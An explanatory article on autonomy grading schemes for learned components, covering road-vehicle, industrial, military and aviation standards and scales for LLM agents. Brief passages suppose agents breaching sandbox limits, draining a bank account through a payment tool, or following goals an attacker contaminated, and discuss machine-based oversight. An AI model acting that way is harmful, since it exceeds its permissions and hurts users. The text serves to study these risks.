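# Staged autonomy levels for learned components in AI systems

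## What is being graded, and why grade it?

Staged autonomy levels are grades for how far a system decides and acts without a person, with rules for raising the grade one step at a time. Engineers and regulators apply them to cars, aircraft, industrial machinery and, more recently, software agents that run on language models. Many of these systems combine programmed parts with parts trained on data. Safety engineers have decades of practice checking programmed parts but far less checking trained ones, so a common plan is to give a trained part little control at first and more as evidence about it builds up.

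### The parts, and what they may do

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. For example, a neural network learns to find pedestrians in camera images through an automatic procedure that adjusts it until its answers match the labels people have attached to example pictures, without anyone writing a description of a pedestrian. A rule-based component is a part whose behaviour engineers wrote out as explicit logic or equations, which an inspector can read and dispute. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA, gives the example of a rule that an aircraft's landing gear should be up when it is more than 5,000 feet above the ground or flying faster than 250 knots, except in emergencies.

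A certified component is a part that an authority has accepted as meeting a safety standard for a stated use, such as an autopilot that a regulator has approved for one type of airliner. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, point out that physically identical humanoid robots bring different hazards in a factory and in a retirement home, so acceptance in one place does not carry over to the other. Being certified is also different from being rule-based. Much rule-based software has never gone through certification, and the definition does not exclude learned components.

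Most autonomous machines mix learned and conventional parts. McDermid and colleagues describe a cycle in which such a machine senses its surroundings, builds an understanding of them, decides, and acts. For example, a barometer senses air pressure, and a calculation turns the pressure into an altitude. Engineers can build the elements of the cycle from conventional parts, learned parts or both. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a typical self-driving car as having eight separate vision components, along with planning and control modules that may be learned or conventional. Autonomy does not require learning. London's Docklands Light Railway, an older autonomous system, works without it because its surroundings are so controlled, with barriers that keep people off the tracks and signals that keep trains apart.

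Control authority is the power to make a decision or command an action that takes effect unless something overrides it. A lane-keeping system has control authority if it turns the steering wheel, but not if it only sounds a buzzer when the car drifts. A safety function is meant to reach or keep a safe state when a particular hazard arises. For example, one might stop a factory press when a hand crosses a light beam.

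An assurance level is the rigour of development and checking that a standard demands, and it rises with how bad a failure would be. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has four levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reports that for software at ASIL C, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, in which the system sheds functions instead of failing outright. At ASIL D, the standard also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, in which a second channel does the same job separately.

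A system's operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which it is designed and approved to work. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. The car needs some way to tell whether those conditions hold, perhaps satellite positioning for the road and a camera for daylight and fog. If the fog detector is itself a learned component, it will sometimes miss fog, and the car will then keep driving outside its domain with no alarm.

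### Why learned components fit older standards badly

Older safety standards assume that engineers write down what a part must do, refine that into a design and then into code, and check each step against the one before. An assessor can then trace a line of code back to the hazard it helps prevent. Salay and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, found that this tracing assumes somebody has fully specified the part's behaviour. With a learned component, training examples replace the written specification, and they can never be complete because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan that a car might meet. For inputs that fall between the examples, the National Academies explain, safety depends on the assumption that the component's responses vary smoothly, which is hard to ensure for some learning methods.

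More documentation would not close this gap. Engineers can write the top-level requirement ("identify pedestrians") and parts of a specification, such as one rule that Salay and colleagues suggest: a pedestrian is under nine feet tall, so software can reject any taller detection. But they think a complete specification of a pedestrian may not exist. Alves and colleagues go further and suggest that the most important reason to use machine learning is that nobody can write the wanted behaviour effectively as explainable logic. If that is right, a standard that requires a full specification excludes learned components from the very jobs they are good at, because those jobs can't be fully specified.

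The other difficulty is that a learned component gives wrong answers at some rate even when it works exactly as its builders intended, and designers have to plan for that. Testing can only estimate the rate, and the errors in any finite period of service may run higher or lower. An average rate also doesn't show where the errors fall. Training usually minimises error over the whole data set, which in practice gives up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones, and the rare cases are often the dangerous ones. Sometimes the component has learned the wrong cue, as in the National Academies' example of a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events and cannot guarantee steady performance across the operating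 domain.

Safety engineers often guard against the failure of a valve or relay by fitting two, since two valves seldom wear out at the same time. Duplicating a network doesn't give the same protection, because both copies will make the same mistake on the same picture. Redundancy therefore has to come from components that differ. Salay and colleagues recommend using pedestrian recognisers with different models and different training sets, so that disagreement between them can reveal a likely error.

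But the misfit is only partial. Salay and colleagues reviewed the software techniques in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 and judged that about 40% of those for individual software units don't apply to learned components. For example, a ban on using one variable name for several purposes is irrelevant to a neural network. The remaining techniques carry over directly or with some adaptation. Failure analysis also still applies, because a network fails the way most software does, by giving a wrong output for some input. Seven years later, McDermid and colleagues took a similar view of autonomous systems in general, that established safety methods still hold but need supplements.

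### Where levels came from

Grading autonomy is older than this problem. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and fully autonomous robots were not available, so they asked how an operator on the surface and a computer should divide the work. Their scale has ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

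A single ladder of this kind doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can sit anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. A ship's radar, for example, might gather echoes and plot collision courses automatically while an officer decides on every turn and makes it by hand. That ship has no obvious place on a single ladder, but it is easy to describe when each stage has its own level.

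The standard for road vehicles returned to a single scale. SAE International, an engineering society, first published it as J3016 in 2014. The 2021 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). The levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task". ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, explains that this task includes the real-time work of driving in traffic but excludes strategic choices, such as where to go.

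- At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises.
- From Level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task, as ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) also states. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over on request.
- At Level 4 the system brings the car to a safe condition by itself, but it works only within a stated operating domain. Level 5 has no such limit.

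Barbara Wendling, who chairs SAE's committee, told the trade magazine *ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International* that the industry looks to these levels for citation in laws, regulations and standards. A reseller's catalogue lists a newer edition, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September, but the listing is unconfirmed.

These scales describe how people and machines divide the work, whether or not the machine contains a learned component. A driverless train with no neural network could score near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. An engineer therefore needs more than these scales to know how far to trust a network.

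### Three different things called a level

"Level" can refer to the share of control that the learned component holds, the role left to people, or the risk posed by a failure. The usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety, describe the component's share of control. The levels used by EASA, the European aviation regulator, mostly describe the role of people. Assurance levels such as ASIL are based on risk. The three are easy to confuse because they tend to rise together, but they can differ, as an imagined aircraft shows.

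An airliner might have a camera in its nose and a neural network that uses the images to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the runway. A rule-based autopilot flies the approach. At first, the autopilot follows radio beams from the ground and uses the network's estimate only for small corrections. After an upgrade, it steers by the network's estimate alone. This sharply increases the network's share of control but changes neither the pilots' job nor the harm at stake. The pilots still watch the approach and break it off if the instruments disagree, and the harm at stake is still that the airliner touches down beside the runway with passengers on board.

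The airline could then keep the upgraded autopilot but give the pilots' job of comparing instruments to a rule-based monitor. The monitor would break off the approach under exactly the conditions in which the pilots would have, and the pilots would do other work unless an alarm sounded. People would do much less, but the network would steer as much as before, subject to the same veto, and a bad landing would hurt as many passengers.

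In the final case, the original equipment and crew procedures are used in a small cargo aircraft that lands on a remote airstrip. The network has the same share of control and the pilots have the same duties, but bad guidance now endangers two people instead of two hundred.

The harm in this example is the harm that the whole job of landing guidance could cause. An engineer who counted only the harm that the network could cause by itself would see it grow in the first case, because a network that can make only small corrections can do only limited damage. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but a comparison of two scales goes wrong if they count differently. Comparing bare level numbers also goes wrong, because "Level 2" on a scale for people's roles doesn't show how many passengers are on board.

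### What people want from levels

One hope is that levels will match effort to risk. Using the most rigorous methods on every part of a car would spend time and money on the radio that would be better spent on the brakes. For learned components, much of the expense is in data. The National Academies describe the accuracy target for such a component as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. A network may need less accuracy if another part, such as a guard that checks its output, can catch its mistakes than if its output goes straight to the controls. But lighter checking is justified only if the grade reflects the risk. A scale that measured only the role of people could give a low grade, and therefore light checking, to a machine that can kill.

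The other hope is to gather evidence about a component before giving it more control. The National Academies find that the case for a learned component rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, above all that the training data varied in every important way that new situations will. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from actual use, and it makes sense to collect it while the component can do little damage. An airline might let the camera network make small corrections for a year, study its errors, and only then consider letting the autopilot steer by it.

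That plan works best if the component doesn't change, but learned components often do. The National Academies expect systems in open environments to need new data and retraining as they encounter unfamiliar things. Alves and colleagues note that changing software in the field usually requires validating the whole modified system, and in 2018 they judged it infeasible to revalidate an entire vehicle each time it learned something small. A network that is retrained after guiding ten thousand landings is not quite the same network that guided them, so that record no longer fully describes it.

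## How much of the system's control does the learned component hold?

The landing network's share of control rose sharply when the autopilot began to steer only by the network's estimates. An industrial safety report and an American military standard both include scales for grading a component's place in a system, and developers who build software on language models have made their own. The same component often gets different grades on these scales, mostly because they measure different things.

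### Usage levels for safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives engineers information but sets no requirements. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), has the same text. The mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it.

TR 5469 gives an example of a classification that engineers can use to judge where AI might still fit. It has two axes. The usage level records how directly the AI part bears on a safety function, and the technology class records how far known methods can show that the part is safe enough. The usage levels are:

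- A1: the AI works inside a safety-related system, and the system can use it to make automated decisions. A network that stops a press when it sees a hand would be at A1.
- A2: the AI works inside a safety-related system that cannot use it to make automated decisions. The report's example is AI for diagnostics.
- B1 and B2: engineers use the AI only while they develop the safety-related system. At B1 the function they develop can make automated decisions, and at B2 it cannot.
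- C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- D: the AI is outside the safety function and has no effect on it, because engineers have isolated it, for instance in a sandbox (a walled-off part of a computer).

Level C is the least obvious. The report's example is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A network that sets the speed of a conveyor belt would be one such case. If it sets the speed badly, the belt jams more often, and the emergency stop has to act each time. The stop is as reliable as before, but it has a small chance of failing each time it acts, so more jams lead to more failures.

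The order of the letters makes sense only as a ranking of closeness to the safety function, not of control authority. A network that helped engineers write the code for the emergency stop, but never ran in the factory, would be at B1, while the network that runs the conveyor all day would be at C. The first network is closer to the safety function because a mistake in the stop's code could disable the protection people rely on when the conveyor malfunctions.

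The technology classes depend on what engineers know how to check. Engineers can develop and review a Class I part under existing functional safety standards. For a Class II part, those standards cover only some of what safety requires, but engineers can identify further requirements and methods to cover the rest. For a Class III part, engineers can neither rely on existing standards nor identify requirements and methods that would fill the gaps. A single component may mix classes, since the C++ library that does a network's arithmetic may be Class I, while the trained model that runs on it is more likely to be Class II or III.

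| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing risk-reduction concepts plus further requirements | No sufficient method known in 2024 |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The bleak entry for Class III follows almost directly from the definition, because the scheme uses Class III for parts that nobody knows how to check. It also reflects current knowledge, so if researchers find a way to verify some type of network, that type moves to Class II without any change in the network itself. The entry is the same at C as at A1, presumably because an engineer at C still has to limit how badly the AI could disturb the safety function, and so has to know something about its behaviour. At D the engineer needs to show only that the isolation holds. Isolating one program from another is conventional engineering,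 and existing standards can deal with it whatever the isolated program contains.

The table also restricts learning after deployment. A component at levels A1 to C may learn only offline, during development, while one at D may keep learning in service. TR 5469's reason is that a model under continuous improvement drifts away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Engineers could presumably still retrain the landing network in the laboratory and check each release as a new component, but at levels A1 to C the network could not adjust itself between landings.

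For Class II, the table has the same entry, "appropriate set of requirements", at every level from A1 to C, so it doesn't show how much more evidence a part needs at A1 than at C. Engineers have to assemble the requirements from existing safety concepts and the research that the report reviews. The table also leaves out severity, which enters only through the older standards. The boundaries depend on judgement too, since according to a note, the rating of a diagnostic function can change with how much safety depends on it.

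A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be a technical specification, a type of document that can contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group from ISO/IEC's AI committee and IEC's functional-safety subcommittee is writing it, with the same scope as the original. The third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which will give examples of application, was a committee draft in May 2026, and its voting and comment period had closed on 11 April.

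### Control and severity in a military standard

*MIL-STD-882E*, the American Department of Defense's standard for system safety, normally rates a hazard by how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. For software it replaces likelihood with control. Engineers can estimate how often a type of valve fails from the history of similar valves, but most software serves one application and has no such history. The 2012 text therefore sorts software into five control categories, numbered from the most control to the least:

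1. Autonomous: the software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing can detect a fault and step in before an accident.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls the hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect a fault and intervene. This category also covers a display that requires an operator to act immediately.
3. Redundant fault tolerant: the software issues commands that a "control entity" must complete, and each hazard has redundant, independent safeguards. Safety-critical information for important decisions also belongs here if it has similar backup.
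4. Influential: the software gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting on it.
5. No safety impact.

A matrix then combines the category with the severity of the worst credible accident to give a criticality index.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
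| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum checking required. At index 4 the developers must do safety-specific testing. At index 3 the testing must be in-depth, and they must also analyse the requirements and the architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. Index 5 requires no safety-specific work once safety engineers have confirmed that the software does not affect safety.

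The "catastrophic" category starts at one death or a loss of ten million dollars, so the airliner carrying two hundred people and the cargo aircraft carrying two fall in the same column. The matrix requires the same rigour for both. Developers can also skip the required tasks, but if they leave the work for index 1 undone, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or to prepare a formal acceptance of the high risk.

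For a learned component, the top of the matrix gives less protection than it appears to. The only difference between index 2 and index 1 is code analysis, and Salay and colleagues point out that the layers of a neural network are more of a generic machine for executing whatever training has put into them. Developers could read every line of the landing network's code and still not know whether it confuses a taxiway with a runway. The testing requirement still applies to such a network, but *MIL-STD-882E* predates most modern networks, and its main text has no separate tasks for training data. The problem also extends beyond machine learning. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on using the automotive standard for military systems, criticizes the military standard for defining few specific measures for reducing risks of a given rating.

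No new edition has replaced MIL-STD-882E. Change 1 came out on 27 September 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E CHANGE 1* (2023), still listed it as active and most current in June 2026. A working group has been preparing a successor, MIL-STD-882F. Slides from October 2023 for NDIA, an American defence-industry association, set out the steps towards a first draft. By a 2024 presentation to NDIA, the group had identified 62 gaps in the current standard. If the responsible bodies approved a revision, the Air Force would publish 882F first and then decide what belonged in an 882G.

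### The landing network in four jobs

Suppose the landing network is installed in a military transport, so that both scales could apply. A bad landing could kill people, so the severity is catastrophic in every entry. Neither document classifies this network, so the entries below are the readings that seem most natural.

| Job of the network | Usage level | Control category | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|---|
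| Display aid for the pilots | A2 or C | 4, 3 or 2 | 3, 2 or 1 |
| Input to a rule-based autopilot | A1 | 3 or 2 | 2 or 1 |
| Controller with a guard and fallback | C, A1 or perhaps D | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Sole controller | A1 | 1 | 1 |

As a display aid, the network shows the pilots its estimate of the aircraft's position. If the display counts as part of a safety-related system, the usage level is A2, because the pilots make every decision. If they fly by their other instruments and the screen is an extra, C fits better. The military category depends even more on crew procedure. The display is in category 4 if it is an extra screen. It is in category 3 if the pilots rely on it when deciding whether to continue the approach, with independent instruments as backup. It is in category 2 if it warns them to climb away at once and the aircraft will crash unless they do. The same network on the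 same screen could therefore need anything from the checks for index 3 to the full set for index 1.

When the network feeds an autopilot, the usage level is A1 because the system makes automated decisions with the network's estimates. A wrong position estimate will make the autopilot steer wrongly however sound its rules are, though an engineer could argue for A2 because the rule-based autopilot makes the decisions. The usage level stays at A1 when the system is upgraded from small corrections to steering by the network alone, so it doesn't reflect the change in control. The military scale can reflect it. While radio beams and other instruments provide enough independent backup, the network is a source of information in category 3. Once the autopilot steers by the network alone and only the watching pilots can catch an error, category 2 fits better, and the index goes from 2 to 1.

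The guarded controller causes the sharpest disagreement. The network moves the controls, and a rule-based guard checks each command and switches to a simpler fallback controller if the aircraft leaves a safe corridor. If the guard and the fallback provide the whole safety function, the network is outside that function and affects it only through how often the guard has to intervene. This is close to the report's example of level C. In that case, a network that flies the aircraft gets a lower usage level than one that supplies numbers to an autopilot. If the guard catches only some dangerous errors, the network is still part of what keeps the aircraft safe, and A1 applies.

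An engineer with a Class III network has a strong reason to argue for D, because the classification table lists no sufficient method for Class III at C, so moving down from A1 to C doesn't help. The definition of D mentions "sufficient segregation and behaviour control", and the engineer could claim that a guard meets it if the guard can cope with anything the network does, however often. Whether the network may fly then depends entirely on how good the guard is, and the table has no test for that.

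*MIL-STD-882E* gives the guard less credit. A controller belongs in category 2 if independent mechanisms can stop it in time, but at catastrophic severity categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1. The guard therefore lowers the required rigour only if it qualifies as the control entity that completes each command, which would put the network in category 3. If the machine's worst accident were critical rather than catastrophic, the guard would let the developers skip the code analysis even in category 2.

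Both scales assign their highest level to a component that is the sole controller. But under the industrial scheme, a Class III network at A1 has no known route to sufficient safety, while the military scheme still allows formal acceptance of high risk.

### Learned parts or a learned whole?

All four classifications assume that an engineer can tell where the network ends and the autopilot begins. In 2017 Salay and colleagues argued that ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, should require such boundaries. They recommended allowing machine learning inside individual components joined by ordinary code, and opposed end-to-end learning, in which one trained model does the whole job. Their example of end-to-end learning was a network that Bojarski and others trained to produce steering commands directly from raw sensor data, without separate parts for finding lanes or planning a path.

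Part of the case against end-to-end networks is that they are hard to inspect. ISO 26262 treats software as a hierarchy of components, so that assessors can understand a complicated system one component at a time and combine what they prove about each. An end-to-end network has no such components. Researchers might find a region inside it that seems to detect lanes, but that structure emerged from training, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange it arbitrarily. An assessor who approved the region would have no assurance that it existed in the next version.

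Salay and colleagues also cite earlier work by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua showing that an end-to-end system can sometimes need exponentially more training examples than a system with a programmed architecture.

They also noticed that a manufacturer could get around their advice by calling the whole end-to-end network one component. ISO 26262 guards against this by restricting the size of components, but the complexity of a trained network is hard to judge. Their count of the existing software techniques that carry over to learned components assumed that manufacturers would follow the advice and confine learning to individual components. An end-to-end network has no separate units on which to use those techniques.

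Research on driving has since moved the other way. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, describe systems that predict where other road users will go. Some use a separate model for each step, and others use one large model for the whole task. In an end-to-end car, one model handles everything between the sensors and the steering. Ullrich and colleagues report that AI can outperform classical approaches in automated driving, which explains the attraction, but they do not expect formal proofs of safety for systems this complex at this stage.

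They also find problems with designs that keep separate components. Engineers often start with a general-purpose model trained by someone else, then fine-tune it, or train it further, for their own task. Fine-tuning changes the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so engineers can't validate the general model once and reuse the result in every car. They have to validate the finished component with data from its own task. Even a component with a clear boundary in the design can therefore lack a safety case that carries over from elsewhere.

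Ullrich and colleagues propose basing assurance on data. Engineers would treat the training data as a set of hidden assumptions about the road, monitor whether the road still matches them, and narrow the operating domain or change the method when it doesn't. Simulation could supply dangerous scenarios cheaply, which would ease the 2017 worry about data, but simulated roads differ from real ones. Ullrich and colleagues leave the details to future research and concede that current methods can't meet the challenges.

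End-to-end driving has made the advice of Salay and colleagues harder to follow, because a manufacturer that uses only small learned components may now give up performance, which can itself matter for safety. Their point about unstable internal structure still holds. The scales don't resolve this trade-off. An end-to-end driving network is at A1 by default and can get a lower grade only if somebody builds a separate guard outside it.

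### When a language model chooses the steps

In a car or an aircraft, engineers usually fix the order of the software's steps, even if a neural network supplies some of the answers. Programs built on language models can also let the model choose the order. People loosely call many of these programs agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, observe that the word covers both a system that only calls a tool and one that pursues a long objective on its own, although the two need different tests.

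Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, separate these cases by how far the model's output determines what the program does next. Their scale, which they adapted from Roucher and others, has five steps:

- Simple processor: the model's output has no effect on the program's course. The program might just print it.
- Router: the output selects one of several paths that a developer has written, such as sending a customer's message to sales or to repairs.
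- Tool call: the model chooses which of the available functions to run and what to feed into it.
- Multi-step agent: the model also decides what to do next and when to stop.
- Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it.

They claim that the more control a user cedes to an agent, the more risks people face, and that developers should not build agents of the last kind, which create their own code. The argument is clearest for security. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that creates its own code could open breaches the developers never foresaw. Errors also accumulate when an agent takes several steps. An inaccurate model that calls one tool may choose the wrong one, but in a multi-step agent the next step then builds on the wrong result.

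Mitchell and colleagues based the general claim on descriptions of agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and the news. They identified the values at stake and considered how more autonomy would affect each. They concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy rose with autonomy, while for efficiency and helpfulness, both benefits and risks rose. This is a reasoned survey of what could go wrong, and it doesn't compare accident rates at different steps of the scale. Their historical example is from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the mistake by cross-checking other warning systems. The example is good evidence for keeping people in the decision, but it fits the scale poorly because the danger came from computers that only displayed information to people.

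Harm also depends on which tools an agent has, so a careless model could do more damage at a lower step than at a higher one. Mitchell and colleagues mention that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. Such an agent needs only the third step, a tool call to a payment function. A program at the fifth step might write and run code to draw a chart inside a sandbox with no network connection.

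The paper describes full autonomy in two ways. The table requires only that the model create and execute new code. The text adds that it does so "beyond predefined constraints", which a good sandbox would prevent. The difference matters because code-writing agents are a common product. Mitchell and her co-authors work at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and tools, and Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, a guide to one of its software libraries, recommends that agents write their actions as code. The guide says that code is more flexible than a fixed format for requesting tools, and that models have seen plenty of it in training. It also advises developers to avoid agents where a fixed workflow will do. The company's product conflicts with its researchers' warning under the table's definition, but not under the text's narrower one.

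Other researchers would grade permission separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a choice developers make, even when the model's ability and environment are fixed. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise grades what an agent may do in deployment, which depends on the surrounding software and the organisation's procedures as well as the model. On either view, two copies of the same code-writing program could deserve very different grades if their permissions differed. The program-flow scale would give them the same grade because it is based only on how the program works.

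*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) finds that greater autonomy changes the kinds of risk as well as their size. A simple agent might misuse a script that someone else wrote, while a more autonomous one might form an unsafe plan because an attacker contaminated one of its intermediate goals. If so, a safeguard that works at the third autonomy level may not address the risks at the fifth, and knowing only that risk has increased would not help an engineer choose a replacement.

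Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) share the conclusion of Mitchell and colleagues in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define full autonomy differently. They use an older three-level scale in which a system achieves set objectives at the first level, adapts to changes around it at the second, and develops its own objectives at the third. A program that writes code to plot a user's sales figures is at the top of the program-flow scale but near the bottom of this one, because the user set the objective. Adewumi and colleagues also consider second-level lethal weapons without responsible human oversight dangerous enough to threaten humanity, so the danger begins below the top level on their scale too.

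Some researchers want full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues list arguments that complete agents would help people understand human intelligence, and that very general AI could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. They respond that people should keep some control over such a system too. That is reasonable, but people can still disagree about how much control is enough, and prohibiting the fifth step settles that only for programs that write their own code.

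Their claim is more convincing when only the program's freedom varies. With the same model, tools and permissions, a developer can list every function that a tool-calling program might run, but not every program that a code-writing one might produce. The comparison does not hold between different systems. The landing network as sole controller might receive a picture, calculate a movement of the controls and repeat this many times a second in a loop that engineers wrote. Its output never changes the program's course, so the program-flow scale puts it on the lowest step, as a simple processor, even though it is landing an aircraft that nobody else can control.

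## What role does each level leave to people?

Whether a person can take over from the landing network depends on what its designers have left for people to do. Some scales grade systems by the role they leave to people. EASA has one for aviation, and researchers have proposed others for robots and AI agents.

### EASA's levels

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which describes three levels with two sublevels each. The levels follow the order in which most companies planned to bring AI into aviation: first to assist people, then to work alongside them, and finally to run operations with more autonomy. They differ in authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The examples in the last column below, which are not EASA's, apply the scale to a landing system built around the network.

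| Level | What the system does | Authority left to the person | Landing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Shows the pilots where the aircraft is |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Suggests breaking off the approach |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the person's direction | Full | Lands while the pilots check each step |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares the work | Partial | Manages speed while the pilot manages attitude, and can swap tasks |
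| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as safeguard | Limited, after an alert | Lands one of many drones that a single operator oversees |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | Lands a drone that has no operator |

A system moves from 1A to 1B when it helps the person choose between courses of action, even if there are only two. For example, a program that proposes a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or change is at 1B.

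At 2A the system can also make and carry out a decision, but the designers fix in advance who does which task. In EASA's example, an aircraft on approach must either land or climb away. The system may decide to land, but the pilot can still climb away. At 2B the person and the system can redistribute tasks during the flight, so they have to communicate and share an understanding of the situation. EASA imagines a virtual co-pilot that discusses changes of plan in ordinary language.

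At levels 2A and 2B, a person must be able to intervene in everything the system decides or does. At 3A, the person can override the system only when safety requires it, as when the operator of a drone fleet gets an alert and ends one drone's flight. At 3B, no person has this role.

The line between 1B and 2A is unclear. EASA puts a system at 2A if it automatically carries out a decision the pilot has made, such as setting the aircraft up for an approach. But a note in the same document also allows automatic action at Level 1, without any effect on the grade. An assistant that lowers the flaps after the pilot has chosen an approach could fit either description. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, which would put this assistant at 2A.

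### A person far away, or nobody

Issue 02 defined Level 3 but gave no guidance for it, which the proposed Issue 03 now provides. EASA (2026) announced the draft, describing Level 3 operations as ones in which the person may be in a remote place or not present, and invited comments until 12 August. A paper that EASA (2026) wrote for a September conference of aviation authorities dates the draft to 3 June and also lists a Level 0. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or being linked to any decision.

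*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, describes two ways to oversee a Level 3 system. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful person. According to the post, EASA intends both methods to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight.

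Delegated oversight fits oddly on a scale based on people's roles, because a machine now does the overseeing. It resembles the airline that gave its pilots' job of comparing instruments to a monitor. People still design and approve the monitor, which could be called human oversight, but nobody is in a position to notice a danger its designers forgot. Responsibility is also less clear. EASA considered that Levels 1 and 2 left existing accountability unchanged, but its conference paper lists who remains responsible under advanced automation among the questions authorities should ask.

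Some pilots would stop much lower on the scale. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told the trade press in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that human operators must remain "the sole decision-making authority". Taken literally, that rules out all of Level 3 and also 2B, where the system makes some decisions independently. It would probably also rule out the part of 2A in which the system decides to land.

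Rulemaking is less advanced than the concept papers. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the first formal proposal, from November 2025, prepares the industry for requirements at Levels 1 and 2 only.

### The user of an AI agent

The user of an AI agent often has no defined job, as a pilot does, so the developer has to decide what to leave to them. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang name five levels after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with one agent that has the same model, tools and computer at each level. The user's request is also the same each time, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since the release of ChatGPT.

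- Operator (Level 1): the user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes lines of code.
- Collaborator (Level 2): they agree on a plan and divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- Consultant (Level 3): the agent plans and does the work, and asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take control directly.
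- Approver (Level 4): the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential action.
- Observer (Level 5): the user can read a log of what the agent does and press an emergency off-switch.

A small change in how an agent words a question can change the user's role from consultant to approver. A Level 3 agent asks what kind of report the user wants, while a Level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it.

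Feng and colleagues claim that autonomy is a choice separate from capability. One agent can work at all five levels, which supports the claim at least for capable agents, since developers can always restrict them. The claim holds less well for weak agents. A developer can let one run unattended, but Feng and colleagues expect that to go well only on simple, well-defined tasks. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy is useful, even though a careless developer can grant more.

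They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. Another program might have more agency because it can use the whole web, but little autonomy because it asks its user about every click.

If developers choose how autonomous an agent is, outsiders need a way to find out what they chose. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent can operate with given tools in a given environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent will not exceed the claimed level. An independent body, perhaps a government institute or a company, would test this claim before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate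 the certificate, in which case the developer would have to apply again, with a quicker procedure for minor updates.

Certificates might also correct a weakness in some AI companies' safety policies, which treat an agent's ability to complete a risky task alone as a warning sign. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself, and another can do so only if its user clicks "approve". The second would look safer in a test without users, although the risk is about the same in practice.

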